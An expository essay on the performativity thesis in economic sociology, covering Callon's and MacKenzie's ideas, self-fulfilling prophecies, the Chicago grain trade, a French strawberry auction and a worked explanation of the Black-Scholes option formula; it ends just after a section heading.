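# The Performativity Thesis: How Economic Models Reshape What They Describe

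## What the performativity thesis claims

The performativity thesis, from economic sociology, holds that an economic model can change a market once traders, lenders or regulators build it into their tools, routines and rules. Sometimes the market comes to look more like the model. Economists, by contrast, usually offer a model as a simplified description of something that would exist whether or not anyone had modelled it. The French sociologist Michel Callon put the thesis forward in 1998, and Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, refined it in a history of modern finance. In *The Performativity of Networks*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2015) calls the strong version "a kind of backhanded compliment from sociology to economics". According to this version, economic models often fit markets well, but they do so because of what economists and their followers did to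 the markets.

### Two kinds of engine

MacKenzie took the title of his book from a remark by the Chicago economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall sought to build an "engine" to analyse the world, "not a photographic reproduction of it". The remark comes from *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman 1953), which defends economic theory against critics who found its assumptions unrealistic. Friedman replied that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's hair and eyes, and would be useless. He argued that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts well enough for its purpose. He was willing to treat cigarette companies as if they sold an identical product in perfect competition when predicting the effect of a cigarette tax on shop prices, but not when predicting how they would respond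 to wartime price controls, because there the assumption gave the wrong answer.

Suppose an economist publishes a formula that calculates house prices from floor area and adds a premium for a garden and another for a station within walking distance. The formula ignores the wallpaper, but on Friedman's view this doesn't matter as long as it predicts sale prices. In this picture, the formula is an engine of inquiry that the economist uses to study the housing market from outside, without affecting it.

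In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) took the word "engine" from Friedman but changed its meaning. He argued that financial economics was "an active force transforming its environment, not a camera passively recording it". The house-price formula would become an engine in this sense too if the mortgage lenders in a city adopted it and refused to lend more than 80 per cent of the value it gives. Buyers without large savings could then no longer bid far above that value. Sellers would find this out, and estate agents would start to set asking prices with the formula in mind.

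This is a problem for Friedman's test. If the lenders' rule pulled prices towards the formula, accurate predictions after lenders adopted the rule are poor evidence that the formula described the market beforehand.

### From Austin's utterances to Callon's economics

The word "performative" comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. *How to Do Things with Words* (Austin, 1962) applies it to utterances that perform an action, or part of one, rather than describe or report anything, and so are neither true nor false. For example, someone who smashes a bottle against a ship's hull and says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" names the ship by saying those words in those circumstances.

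Such utterances are common in markets. MacKenzie gives the example of a trader in a Chicago futures pit who makes a binding deal by saying "done" to an offer. It is harder to apply the idea to a theory, because reciting a formula doesn't bring prices into line with it. The philosopher Uskali Mäki objects in *Performativity* that stretching Austin's word in this way blurs the difference between constituting a thing and causing it.

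Michel Callon (1998) extended the idea of performativity in his *Introduction* to *The Laws of the Markets*, where he wrote that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy" and does not merely observe how it works. He defined economics very broadly, to include accounting and marketing as well as the academic discipline. In the house-price case, a bank's valuation manual and a surveyor's spreadsheet both count as economics. Accounting suits Callon's argument well because a way of measuring profit changes the behavior of the people whose profits it measures. He cites earnings per share, which firms adopted as an incentive for managers. Managers then found ways to raise the reported figure, such as putting off maintenance and research. Economic sociologists often insisted that markets are embedded in society, and Callon replied that the economy is "embedded not in society but in economics".

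If economics includes whatever people use to equip a market, the claim that economics shapes markets comes close to being true by definition. MacKenzie concentrates on the academic discipline, so his version could more easily be false, which makes it more interesting. One of his illustrations is the "Chicago Boys", economists from the Catholic University of Chile whom Friedman and his colleagues trained between 1955 and 1964. They later tried to rebuild the Chilean economy on free-market lines, especially under General Pinochet. Few economists get that close to power, but the case shows what MacKenzie means by the performativity of economics, which is that people use economics as part of economic processes and not only to describe them.

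### MacKenzie's classes, and the evidence each one needs

MacKenzie divides performativity into classes that nest inside one another, and each step inwards calls for more evidence.

*Generic performativity*, the broadest category, means that people who take part in markets or regulate them use a theory, model or procedure from economics. To establish it for the house-price formula, a researcher would look for the formula in lenders' manuals and watch loan officers at work. The researcher would also have to inspect the software because, as MacKenzie warns, a procedure or device may incorporate economics that its users never mention.

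Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, worried that the standard for performativity might be too low. An options exchange, unlike Halley's comet, exists only because people keep turning up to trade. In this loose sense, people "perform" every market and every other social practice, which is not very interesting. Generic performativity is a slightly stronger claim because it could easily be false of a given model, since many formulas are never used outside academic journals. Still, finding that lenders use the formula does not show whether their use of it matters.

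*Effective performativity* requires that the use of economics make a difference to what happens. Watching people use a model will not normally show whether it does, because loan officers, for example, might decide by instinct and run the formula afterwards. MacKenzie cites a real dispute of this kind over the American auctions of radio spectrum, which economists have celebrated as a triumph of game theory. Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah in effect suggested that the auctions would have come out much the same without the theory. Ideally one would compare the same process with and without the economics. For the formula, that might mean comparing two similar cities, only one of which has lenders who adopted it. But the cities will differ in other ways as well, and MacKenzie accepts that some conjecture usually remains.

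This kind of effect can be unrelated to the model's accuracy. If the formula lets lenders approve a loan in two days instead of three weeks, more houses may be sold, but the formula may fit sale prices no better or worse than before.

*Barnesian performativity* occurs when using a model makes the world more like the model. To detect it, a researcher has to measure the gap between the model and the world before and after adoption. Suppose that sale prices in the city differed from the formula's values by 15 per cent on average before the lenders adopted it, and by 5 per cent three years later. MacKenzie would call this consistent with Barnesian performativity, but not proof of it. The formula may already have been right about what houses were worth, and buyers may have been slowly learning this for themselves. A researcher could also look for the mechanism. If the lenders' rule narrowed the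 gap, it should have narrowed most among buyers who borrow heavily and hardly at all among those who pay cash.

Even the gap between the formula's price and the actual price is hard to measure, because a house has an asking price, an agreed price and a registered price. And if the formula includes a term for the quality of the neighbourhood, which nobody can observe directly, a poor fit may be due to the value someone entered for that term. MacKenzie makes both points about financial models, where they cause much argument.

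MacKenzie also gives a small real example. In the 1960s William Sharpe developed the Capital Asset Pricing Model, an account of how share prices reflect risk. It implied that all investors hold risky assets in the same proportions. This was plainly false, and it troubled Sharpe himself. Financial economists also found that professional managers' stock picks did not systematically beat the market, which encouraged firms to launch index funds, which simply hold the shares in a market index. As more people bought these funds, more people held the same portfolio, and the prediction became what MacKenzie calls "less untrue".

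*Counterperformativity* is the opposite effect, in which using a model makes the world less like it. The evidence would be a gap between the model and the world that widens because people use the model. Suppose the economist had fitted the house-price formula to a run of calm years. Lenders come to trust it and ask for smaller deposits, so buyers bid against each other with borrowed money until prices are 25 per cent away from the formula. MacKenzie added this class himself, noting that it was not explicit in Callon, and later returned to it with the literary theorist Alice Bamford in their essay *Counterperformativity*.

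### Barnes's loops and Merton's bank

The name "Barnesian" honours the sociologist Barry Barnes, who in the 1980s argued that self-validating loops run all through social life. If an absolute monarch declares Robin Hood an outlaw, he is an outlaw. A leader is someone whom followers regard as a leader. Money is whatever people collectively treat as money. (MacKenzie had earlier called this class "Austinian", and dropped the label because readers took him to be invoking the philosophy of language.)

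David Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, asks what makes a metal disc a coin. The disc is a coin because people call it one and treat it as one, not because of anything in the metal. Each person who does so relies on others doing the same, so the belief that it is a coin is about nothing more than everyone else's belief and conduct. Yet the belief is not mistaken, and it has material consequences, since a person without coins may be unable to eat.

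A price formula is only partly like this. The disc is money if everyone agrees that it is, but a house could remain unsold at the formula's price even if everyone agreed that the price was right.

The performativity thesis partly overlaps with an older idea, the self-fulfilling prophecy. Robert K. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) illustrates it with a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which makes the view come true. He noted that astronomers do not alter the orbit of Halley's comet by predicting its return. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour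 so that it fails to come true.

Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. With so many other jobs closed to them, thousands of Black workers then took jobs with employers facing strikes. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers. MacKenzie would like a similar comparison for economic models, between what happens with and without their use.

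Some think the thesis says only that a model can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, lists "Barnesian performativity" among the later rediscoveries and renamings of Merton's concept. MacKenzie concedes that one could read his term that way, but gives three reasons for keeping it.

First, he wants a vocabulary for describing the strong cases as part of a more general process, the building of economics into the infrastructure of markets. This is a matter of convenience and need not trouble a defender of Merton.

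A stronger reason is that "prophecy" suggests an effect that depends on people's beliefs, and a model built into a procedure or a piece of software (a calculative device, in Callon's vocabulary) does not depend on belief in this way. The depositors ruin the bank because they believe the rumour, and the bank would survive if they stopped believing it in time. But a loan officer may think the house-price formula is useless, or may never have heard of it, and the system will still reject the loan.

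MacKenzie's remaining objection is that Merton's term suggests pathology, an arbitrary or mistaken belief that comes true only because people spread it. Bloor thinks this suggestion comes only from Merton's choice of examples, since a sound bank also stays sound partly because its depositors believe in it. That seems right, and it weakens the case for a new word. But MacKenzie also makes a more substantial point, using the case of options, that most formulas could not make themselves true for long, however eminent their backers.

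### Options and arbitrage

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a set price on or up to a set date. A call option is a right to buy, a put option is a right to sell, and the set price is called the strike price. For example, when a share trades at $50, a three-month call option with a strike price of $55 might cost $2. If the share rises to $65, the holder can buy it at $55 and sell it at $65, making $8 after the cost of the option. If the share never rises above $55, the holder lets the option lapse and loses the $2.

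Arbitrage is trading that profits from price differences at little or no risk. If the same share sells for $50 on one exchange and $51 on another, a trader can buy on the first and sell on the second at the same moment. Such trades tend to close the price gap.

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the value of a call option. MacKenzie imagines that they had made an algebra mistake, so that their formula gave double the correct value, or half, and that traders had adopted it without noticing. A call option with a strike price of $10 on the $50 share from the earlier example is worth about $40, because it gives the right to buy the share for $10. At the doubled price of $80, anyone could sell the option, buy the share for $50 and be certain of keeping the other $30, because they would already own the share if the option's buyer asked for it. At the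 halved price of $20, anyone could buy the option, exercise it immediately to get the share for another $10, and sell the share for a profit of $20. Traders who kept using the mistaken formula would keep losing money to people who made these trades.

The housing market has much weaker defences of this kind. Nobody can borrow a house, sell it and buy back an identical one when the price falls, so lenders could probably keep using a mistaken house-price formula for much longer than traders could keep using a mistaken option formula.

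## How models become tools for calculating

To profit from a mispriced option, a trader must work out what it should cost before other traders do. Economic models usually assume that people can make such calculations. In his introduction to *The Laws of the Markets*, Callon asked how people become able to make them. He argued that they need a list of the possible states of the world (roughly, who might end up owning what), a ranking of those states, and a description of the actions that would bring each about, which is more than most people keep in their heads.

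Callon argued that calculation is a collective practice, which depends on written figures and records as much as on brains. He rejected the view of some psychologists and economists that it is a mental ability individuals simply have. He also rejected the view that some cultures encourage calculation and others discourage it, citing Bai Gao's work on Japan, where the criteria for judging economic efficiency changed after the Second World War to favour cooperation and the long term. Gao argued that culture could not explain this switch from one way of calculating to another, and Callon inferred that it could hardly explain how people begin to calculate at all. This inference is a little hasty, since a lasting culture might explain a lasting difference between societies without explaining a sudden change in one of them. But it led Callon to look for the equipment people use to calculate.

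### Four terms

The house-price formula can illustrate Callon's terms for this equipping of markets. *Disentanglement* means cutting the ties between a good and particular people or places, so that it can change hands. A family may have lived in a house for three generations, but a buyer wants it free of the family's claims. Once the sale is complete, the two sides are "quits", as Callon puts it, and can go back to being strangers.

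*Framing* means drawing a boundary around what counts in the calculation. The formula's frame includes floor area, the garden and the station but leaves out the dogs. *Overflowing* happens when something left outside the frame has effects anyway. If the buyer turns the house into a bar, the noise lowers the value of the houses next door, whose owners had no part in the contract.

Finally, an *agencement* (French for an arrangement) is a combination of people and equipment that can act as a unit. MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu (2007), in *Do Economists Make Markets?*, stress that these arrangements are both human and nonhuman, and both social and technical. A loan officer with valuation software and the bank's manual can value forty houses in an afternoon, which the same officer could not do with a pencil. On Callon's view, someone looking for the rational agent of economic theory should therefore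 examine the officer, the software and the manual together.

### Standardising grain in Chicago

MacKenzie illustrates disentanglement and framing with the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago, drawing on the historian William Cronon. Traders there wanted to deal in futures, which are standardised contracts to buy or sell a set quantity of something at a set price on a set future date. Futures suit farmers and flour mills, who want to know their prices in advance, and speculators, who accept the risk of price changes in the hope of a profit. But the wheat may not have been harvested when the contract is made, so the buyer cannot open a sack and inspect the grain.

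Sacks were the first obstacle, because each one held a bill of lading that identified its owner, and the grain remained the grower's property until it reached the final purchaser. Then railroad cars and steam-powered elevators (large storage buildings) replaced the sacks. Operators tipped grain from many farms into the same bins, where nobody could separate it again. A grower now held a paper receipt that entitled the holder to an equal quantity of similar grain, but not to the original wheat.

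Someone then had to decide what "similar" meant. In Chicago, the bushel changed from a unit of volume to a unit of weight so that scales on top of the elevators could measure it. Inspectors, employed first by the Chicago Board of Trade and later by the state of Illinois, sorted the wheat into grades, so it no longer mattered whose field it came from. "No. 1 white winter wheat" had to be plump, well cleaned and free from other grains, while No. 2 was sound but not as clean.

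With these grades, people could trade wheat that did not yet exist. Suppose in March a flour mill agrees to buy the standard 5,000 bushels of No. 2 for July delivery at $1.00 a bushel, and by July the price has risen to $1.10. The mill would normally collect the difference of 10 cents a bushel, or $500, instead of taking delivery. This money covers the extra cost of buying wheat from its usual supplier. If the mill wanted to get out of the contract in May, it could sell an identical one to anybody, without finding the original seller.

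The trade never became entirely separate from physical wheat, however. The grades depended on the inspectors' honesty, which people in Chicago often had reason to doubt. American law treated a contract that could be settled only in cash as a wager, and Illinois banned gambling, so the exchanges had to keep physical delivery possible. This allowed "corners", in which speculators bought futures and most of the available grain, and could then dictate terms to anyone who had sold futures without owning wheat. A corner's success could depend on whether enough ships got through the ice in Duluth Harbor to reach Chicago.

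People in the grain trade made a good calculable without needing economic theory, so this counts as performativity only under Callon's very broad definition of economics. Under MacKenzie's narrower definition, it would count only if traders or regulators used something from the academic discipline.

### A textbook market for strawberries

In 1981 a group of growers set up a computerised auction for table strawberries at Fontaines-en-Sologne, a French village of 848 people. The sociologist Marie-France Garcia-Parpet studied it in *The Social Construction of a Perfect Market* (1986), which influenced Callon's work. Before the auction, growers sold about three quarters of the region's table strawberries to brokers, shippers and Paris agents. They learned the price a week or two after handing over the fruit, and waited still longer for the money. In return, the wholesalers often paid advances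 and bought everything else the growers produced.

The local chamber of agriculture had recently appointed a young economic adviser, Bernard Foucher, who had learned some neoclassical economics as a law student. He wanted to "get competitive mechanisms working again". Most of the organisations turned him down, but six of the region's largest growers took an interest. They persuaded others to join, won over a few shippers and bought a computer.

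Garcia-Parpet describes a typical day. At about half past twelve the growers lay out their strawberries in a hall, in trays labelled by variety, quality and origin. The auctioneer enters the details into the computer and prints a catalogue, and the buyers inspect the fruit. A bell rings and everybody goes to their seats. For each lot, an electronic board shows a high price, which falls until a buyer stops it by pressing a switch. The grower then accepts or refuses the price with a gesture. The buyers sit in a room above the sellers, and both groups can see the board but not each other.

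This design came close to meeting the four conditions of perfect competition in economics textbooks. First, no single buyer or seller can noticeably influence the price. With about thirty-five growers and ten buyers a day, the auction was too small to guarantee this, but selling the fruit in many separate lots helped. Second, the product must be uniform, which the labels and quality rules achieved well enough. Third, people must be free to enter and leave the market, and growers could refuse a price, store the fruit overnight or phone home to stop the picking. Fourth, everyone must know what is on offer and at what price, which the hall, the catalogue and the board were meant to ensure.

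Before 1981, Sologne strawberries sold for well below national prices. Afterwards they generally sold at national prices or up to 40 per cent above them. The auction probably caused much of the change, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much, because growers who saw their trays next to their neighbours' also began to produce better fruit. Comparing growers inside the auction with those outside it would not help much either, because local shippers had to pay more to stop other growers from joining.

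It is harder still to say how much credit economic theory deserves. Garcia-Parpet argues that the theory guided every detail of the design. But a strawberry auction had already opened in south-western France in 1979, and the growers' union organised trips to see how auctions worked elsewhere. Bernard de Raymond (2010), in *Dispositifs d'intermédiation marchande et politique des marchés*, lists auctions of this type among French experiments in organising the fruit and vegetable trade between the 1950s and the late 1970s. Foucher told Garcia-Parpet that he had first favoured strengthening the cooperatives, and that the auction was only one of his ideas. The growers might have copied an existing auction without using economic theory. The case is good evidence that people can build a market resembling the model, but weaker evidence that they needed the model to do it.

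Keeping the resemblance also took work. Shippers phoned one another every day and made secret agreements. These agreements sometimes became apparent when a grower put a rejected lot up for sale again and the buyers stopped the clock at exactly the same price as before. The organisers responded by reviewing each buyer's membership every year, although the rules made renewal automatic. Some growers also broke the rules by selling directly to shippers when it suited them. Late in one season, the auction started at five o'clock instead of one for the convenience of a buyer who was taking about half the fruit.

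Garcia-Parpet returned in 1998 and did further interviews in 2002. By then about 80 per cent of the local crop went through the auction, but supermarkets wanted prices fixed a week in advance, and four shippers accounted for 72 per cent of purchases. The growers had created the auction to make the shippers compete, but its managers were now defending those same shippers against supermarket buying offices that wanted to bypass them. Economists told Garcia-Parpet that auctions of this kind were "outdated" because they made prices too volatile.

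### Calculating with a prosthesis

Healy calls calculative devices "cognitive prostheses". They let people do calculations that a theory assumes but that were previously beyond them. The textbook model assumes a buyer who knows the quantity, quality and price of everything on offer. A shipper who drove from farm to farm could not know this, however clever he was. At the auction he walks round the hall, reads the catalogue and watches the board, and then only has to decide when to press the switch. In the options market the difficulty was more with arithmetic, and traders could use sheets of prices that Fischer Black had calculated from the formula.

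The metaphor fits the catalogue better than it fits the building. Putting buyers and sellers in separate rooms only takes an ability away, since a shipper can no longer nod or wink at a grower he has known for twenty years. A device can make people behave more as a model describes by extending what they can do, but also by preventing them from doing things the model leaves out.

Healy contrasts calculative devices with two better-known ways economics might affect people. Economics might serve as a ceremonial gloss, as when a firm describes its decisions in the language of rational choice without changing how it makes them. Or it might indoctrinate people, which worries experimental economists because their subjects are often economics students, who may have picked up ideas about how they are supposed to behave.

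One way to tell these apart is to ask what would happen if people stopped believing in the theory. Indoctrination should wear off, whereas the strawberry auction, like the lenders' software, would carry on. The auction even affected growers who never took part in it, because newspapers printed its prices and shippers had to match them. MacKenzie and his co-editors mention experiments in which capuchin monkeys traded as neoclassical economics predicts, without being persuaded of the theory, once researchers had put them in a suitable environment.

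Belief still matters when people decide whether to build or adopt the device. Before the auction opened, the growers held meetings, went on their trips and argued with their relatives, and Garcia-Parpet thinks the auction would have failed without shared confidence that it could work.

The philosopher Francesco Guala, another contributor to *Do Economists Make Markets?*, doubts that this is performativity in the full sense. He compares market design to scientists building a laboratory set-up in which their theory holds, and reserves the term "performativity" for cases where economics changes individual behaviour directly. The distinction is useful, but it would exclude much of what interests Callon, who does not separate individuals from their equipment.

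### The virtualists' objection

The anthropologist Daniel Miller thinks Callon has mistaken economists' picture of markets for markets themselves. Miller agrees that economists, auditors and consultants have become better at making the world resemble their models, which he and James Carrier called "virtualism" in a 1998 collection. But he regards the resemblance as superficial. MacKenzie and colleagues quote passages from his *Turning Callon the Right Way Up* (2002) in which he insists that the disembedded markets of economic theory have not come into being. He wants to separate the market as "a ritual and ideological system" from what people do when they buy and sell.

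Shopping gives this objection some force. Someone choosing a family car may think about their children, their neighbours and the car their father drove, and a good salesman will encourage them to. The sale then goes through because of these entanglements, so a theorist who describes it as a transaction between calculating strangers describes only the terms of the exchange.

Petter Holm defended Callon with the example of tradable fishing quotas, which turn fish from a common heritage into something close to private property and turn people who fish into owners and investors. Virtualists had described this change as economists imposing an abstraction. Holm replied that models are "constituent parts of market practices". Scientists had to make wild fish into something that officials could count and manage before anybody could own a share of the catch. Fishermen need a quota even if they regard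 the scheme as ideology.

Callon himself replied in *Why virtualism paves the way to political impotence* (2005), which turned the dispute into one about politics. The charge of impotence fits his wider view. If models are working parts of markets, people who dislike a market can try to rebuild it with different parts, and he has urged researchers to help them. Dismissing the models as illusions would give up that chance. Miller answered him the same year in *Reply to Michel Callon* (2005).

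The strawberry auction partly supports both men. Real money changed hands at prices the new device had helped to set, which is hard to dismiss as ritual. But few growers from the nearby village of Fresnes joined, apparently because many growers there were related to a local broker. Callon can accept this because he never claimed that disentanglement was complete, but his vocabulary makes it a little too easy to accept. If a tie that disappears counts as disentanglement and one that survives counts as overflowing, no observation about ties could count against him. Evidence could at least count against MacKenzie, who asks whether the market moved closer to the model after people began to use it.

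### Who builds the exchange?

MacKenzie also tested Callon's account against a well-known puzzle about collective action. Callon holds that *homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic theory, exists, but only where suitable equipment has produced him. Chicago's traders ought to be among the best examples, yet some of them worked unpaid to build an options exchange. An exchange benefits every trader who uses it, including those who did nothing to set it up, so a purely self-interested trader should leave the committee work to others, and if every trader did so, the exchange would never be built.

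The strawberry growers faced the same problem. The founders spent long evenings planning the auction and shared the financial risk, while growers who stayed out got better prices from the shippers without doing either. Garcia-Parpet writes that "the practices which constitute the market are not market practices."

People who worked unpaid may still have been acting in their own interest, however. The strawberry founders were large producers, and at least five of the six had children who might take over the farm. A better market could have been worth the evenings they gave up, even if all their neighbours benefited without helping. Some of the Chicago traders may have made a similar calculation about the business a new exchange would bring them. Anyone who helped despite having little to gain is harder to explain.

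Callon could also reply that a trader may calculate ruthlessly in the pit and act generously on a committee, because the equipment for calculating is in the pit. This is plausible, but it limits what the equipment can explain. The equipment would make people behave like *homo economicus* only while they are trading, and the exchange would still depend on their behaving differently at other times.

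## The Black-Scholes formula and the market it assumes

Chicago traders built the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, the year Black and Scholes published *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*. Their formula gives an exact price for an option, so a researcher can measure how far actual prices are from it.

Several economists had already produced similar formulas. They calculated what an option would pay on average when it expired, then discounted that amount for time and risk. This required knowing how fast investors expected the stock to rise and how much extra return they wanted for taking a risk, and nobody could observe either. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) recounts that Case Sprenkle, who published one of these formulas in 1961, tried to estimate such quantities from market prices but couldn't. Black and Scholes found a formula that needed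 neither quantity.

### Removing the risk

Duffie (1997), in *Black, Merton, and Scholes*, explains the idea with a market that lasts one day. A stock costs $100 today and will cost either $102 or $98 tomorrow, and overnight interest is zero. A call option with a $100 strike price that expires tomorrow will then be worth $2 or nothing.

Suppose a trader buys half a share for $50 and sells one option. If the stock rises, the half-share is worth $51 and the trader owes the option's buyer $2, which leaves $49. If the stock falls, the half-share is worth $49 and the trader owes nothing, so the trader has $49 either way. With interest at zero, a certain $49 tomorrow is worth $49 today. The position should therefore cost $49 to set up, which means the option must cost $1. If it cost $1.20, the trader could borrow $48.80 to set up the position, repay the loan the next day and keep 20 cents without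 any risk.

The calculation doesn't use the probability that the stock will rise. Investors' beliefs about that probability affect the option's price only through the price of the stock and the interest rate. Duffie explains that if investors thought a rise was 99 per cent certain, and didn't much mind risk, they would already have bid the stock up to nearly $102.

A real stock keeps moving and can reach many different prices, but a trader who has sold an option can still offset small movements by holding the right number of shares. This number, the hedge ratio, is the amount by which the option's price changes when the stock's price changes by $1. It is close to 1 when the option is almost sure to pay and close to 0 when it is almost sure to lapse. The ratio therefore changes as the stock moves and time passes, so the trader has to keep buying and selling shares.

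Black and Scholes illustrate what happens if the trader doesn't do this in time. A stock costs $15, an option on it costs $5, and the hedge ratio is one half. The trader buys one share and sells two options, which takes $5 of the trader's own money. If the stock rises to $20, the two options rise from $10 to $15.75 in total, and the trader's $5 falls to $4.25. If the stock falls to $10, the options fall to $5.75, and the trader again has $4.25. Smaller movements cause proportionately smaller losses. The options also lose value as their expiry date approaches, which helps the trader who sold them.

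### Why the position must earn the riskless rate

To derive a price from the hedge, Black and Scholes needed to know what return the hedged position would earn. They concluded that it must earn the riskless interest rate, the rate a lender gets from a borrower who is certain to repay.

Black and Scholes first justified this with the Capital Asset Pricing Model, in which investors earn extra return only for risk they cannot remove by spreading their money over many assets. That risk is an asset's tendency to rise and fall with the whole market. The position in the illustration loses 75 cents whether the stock goes up or down, so its losses are unrelated to the market's direction, which is all the model requires for the position to earn no extra return. Black and Scholes also claimed that a trader could diversify the risk away by holding many such positions. This seems too optimistic, since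 most of the positions would lose money together on a day when the whole market moved sharply.

Robert C. Merton, a young economist at MIT and the son of the sociologist who wrote about the Last National Bank, disliked the Capital Asset Pricing Model because it seemed to rest on an implausible account of investors' preferences. He pointed out that if the trader adjusted the hedge continuously, no risk would remain. The position would then have to earn the riskless rate, because otherwise traders could make unlimited certain profits by arbitrage. This argument does not depend on a theory of how investors feel about risk, but it requires them to trade at every instant.

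Black and Scholes resisted the argument at first, but their published paper contains both derivations. Black still preferred the older one in 1989, because trading costs might make the arbitrage impractical. MacKenzie argues that having several derivations makes the formula more robust, since it may survive the failure of one. This is true of trading costs but less true of sudden jumps in the stock price, because both derivations assume that the price moves in very small steps.

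### The equation and a worked price

Let C be the value of the option, S the price of the stock, t the time, r the riskless interest rate and σ (sigma) the stock's volatility. Over a short period, the trader's shares cancel the direct effect of the stock's movement on the option. What remains is the effect of time passing and an effect that depends on the square of the stock's movement. If the trader adjusts the hedge continuously, the squared movements add up to an amount that the volatility fixes in advance. The change in the position is then certain, and setting it equal to riskless interest gives the Black-Scholes equation:

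∂C/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²C/∂S² + rS ∂C/∂S = rC

Here ∂C/∂t is the rate at which the option's value changes with time if the stock price stays fixed, ∂C/∂S is the hedge ratio, and ∂²C/∂S² is the rate at which the hedge ratio changes with the stock price.

The stock's expected return is missing from the equation. Black noticed this when he first derived it, but he couldn't solve the equation, although physicists would have recognised it as a version of the one that describes the flow of heat. He and Scholes later reasoned that if the expected return made no difference, they could choose any value they liked. They took Sprenkle's formula, supposed that the stock would grow at the riskless rate, discounted the option's average payoff at the same rate, and checked that the result satisfied their equation. It was the call formula:

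C = S N(d₁) − K e⁻ʳᵀ N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

K is the strike price, T is the time to expiry in years, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is a constant, about 2.718. K e⁻ʳᵀ is the amount that would grow to K by expiry if lent at the riskless rate. N(d) is the probability that a variable following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below d, which anyone can look up in a table. N(d₁) is also the hedge ratio.

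For example, a stock costs $100 and a one-year call option on it has a strike price of $100. The interest rate is 5 per cent and the stock's volatility is 20 per cent. Since ln(100/100) is zero, d₁ is (0.05 + 0.02)/0.20, or 0.35, and d₂ is 0.15. The table gives N(0.35) = 0.637 and N(0.15) = 0.560, and the discounted strike price is $95.12. The first part of the formula comes to $63.68 and the second to $53.23, so the option is worth the difference, $10.45.

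A trader can also use these figures to hedge. Someone who sells the option for $10.45 borrows $53.23 and buys 0.637 of a share for $63.68. If the stock rises to $101, the option gains about 65 cents and the shares gain about 64. The hedge ratio is now 0.655, so the trader borrows a little more to buy more stock. If the stock falls, the trader sells some. Neuberger (2023) explains in *The Black-Scholes paper* that, if the assumptions hold, the trader ends up with one whole share and a $100 debt when the stock finishes above $100, and with no shares and no debt when it finishes below. In the first case, the option's buyer pays $100 for the share, which covers the debt.

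The numbers in the same example satisfy the equation. The three terms on the left are −$6.41, $3.75 and $3.18 a year. They add up to $0.52, which is 5 per cent interest on $10.45.

### Volatility and the flat line

The formula takes five numbers, and a trader can look up four of them. The fifth, volatility, measures how much the stock's price fluctuates, and is defined as the standard deviation of the stock's continuously compounded yearly returns. If volatility is 20 per cent, the return in about two years out of three will be within 20 percentage points of the average. Past prices are some guide to volatility, but the option's value depends on how much the stock will fluctuate before the option expires.

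Anyone who knows an option's market price can also run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would produce that price, called the option's implied volatility. If the option in the example sold for $12.34 instead of $10.45, its implied volatility would be 25 per cent.

The model treats volatility as a property of the stock, so it is the same for all options on that stock that expire on the same day, whatever their strike prices. With a volatility of 20 per cent, the formula gives $16.70 for a strike price of $90, $10.45 for $100 and $6.04 for $110. Working backwards from each of these prices gives an implied volatility of 20 per cent, so a graph of implied volatility against strike price would be a flat line. But if the option with the $110 strike sold for $8.03, its implied volatility would be 25 per cent, and the market would be pricing the options as if the stock had two different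 volatilities.

MacKenzie calls this the model's key econometric test. It avoids the difficulty that the neighbourhood term caused in the house-price formula, because a researcher looking for the flat line needs to know only whether the options imply the same volatility, not what the stock's true volatility is. But the test can't show whether the implied volatility is correct. If every option implied 25 per cent and the stock then fluctuated by 20 per cent, the line would be flat even though every option had been too expensive. The line has not stayed flat; there has been a volatility skew since 1987.

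### The same hedge without the theory

Edward Thorp and Sheen Kassouf were using the hedge ratio before Black and Scholes published anything. Thorp was a mathematician who had learned to beat casinos at blackjack by counting cards. Kassouf had written a doctoral thesis on warrants, which are call options that a company issues on its own stock. In their book *Beat the Market* (1967), they drew curves to show how a warrant's price usually varied with the stock's price, and looked for warrants priced above the curve. They sold these short, which means they borrowed and sold them, planning to buy them back later for less. To protect themselves, they also bought some of the stock, using the slope of the curve as the hedge ratio. Where the slope was one third, they bought one share for every three warrants they sold. Kassouf more than doubled $100,000 in four years by trading this way.

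In 1967 Thorp also began to use his own formula. He had assumed that the stock would grow at the riskless rate because he had no better figure, and he later told MacKenzie that this was "guesswork not proof". His formula was the same as the Black-Scholes formula except that he didn't discount the payoff. When Thorp read Black and Scholes's work, he quickly saw that the formulas differed because brokers in the warrant market kept the money from a short sale until the trader closed the position, so the trader couldn't earn interest on it.

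Black and Scholes wrote that Thorp and Kassouf "fail to pursue" the fact that, in equilibrium, the hedged position must earn only the riskless rate. But Thorp had good reason not to pursue it, since his hedged positions regularly earned far more. He was looking for mispricings, whereas Black and Scholes asked what the price would be if nobody could find any. Their theory gave a reason for the formula that Thorp had guessed. Neuberger considers this their real achievement, because they showed what the price must be, while earlier formulas gave only what it ought to be from someone's point of view.

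However, that "must" depends on the assumptions. Thorp and Kassouf's profits are fairly good evidence that warrant prices in the 1960s did not match the theory, although some of the profit may have been compensation for the risk that remained between adjustments of the hedge.

### The assumptions and the facts in 1973

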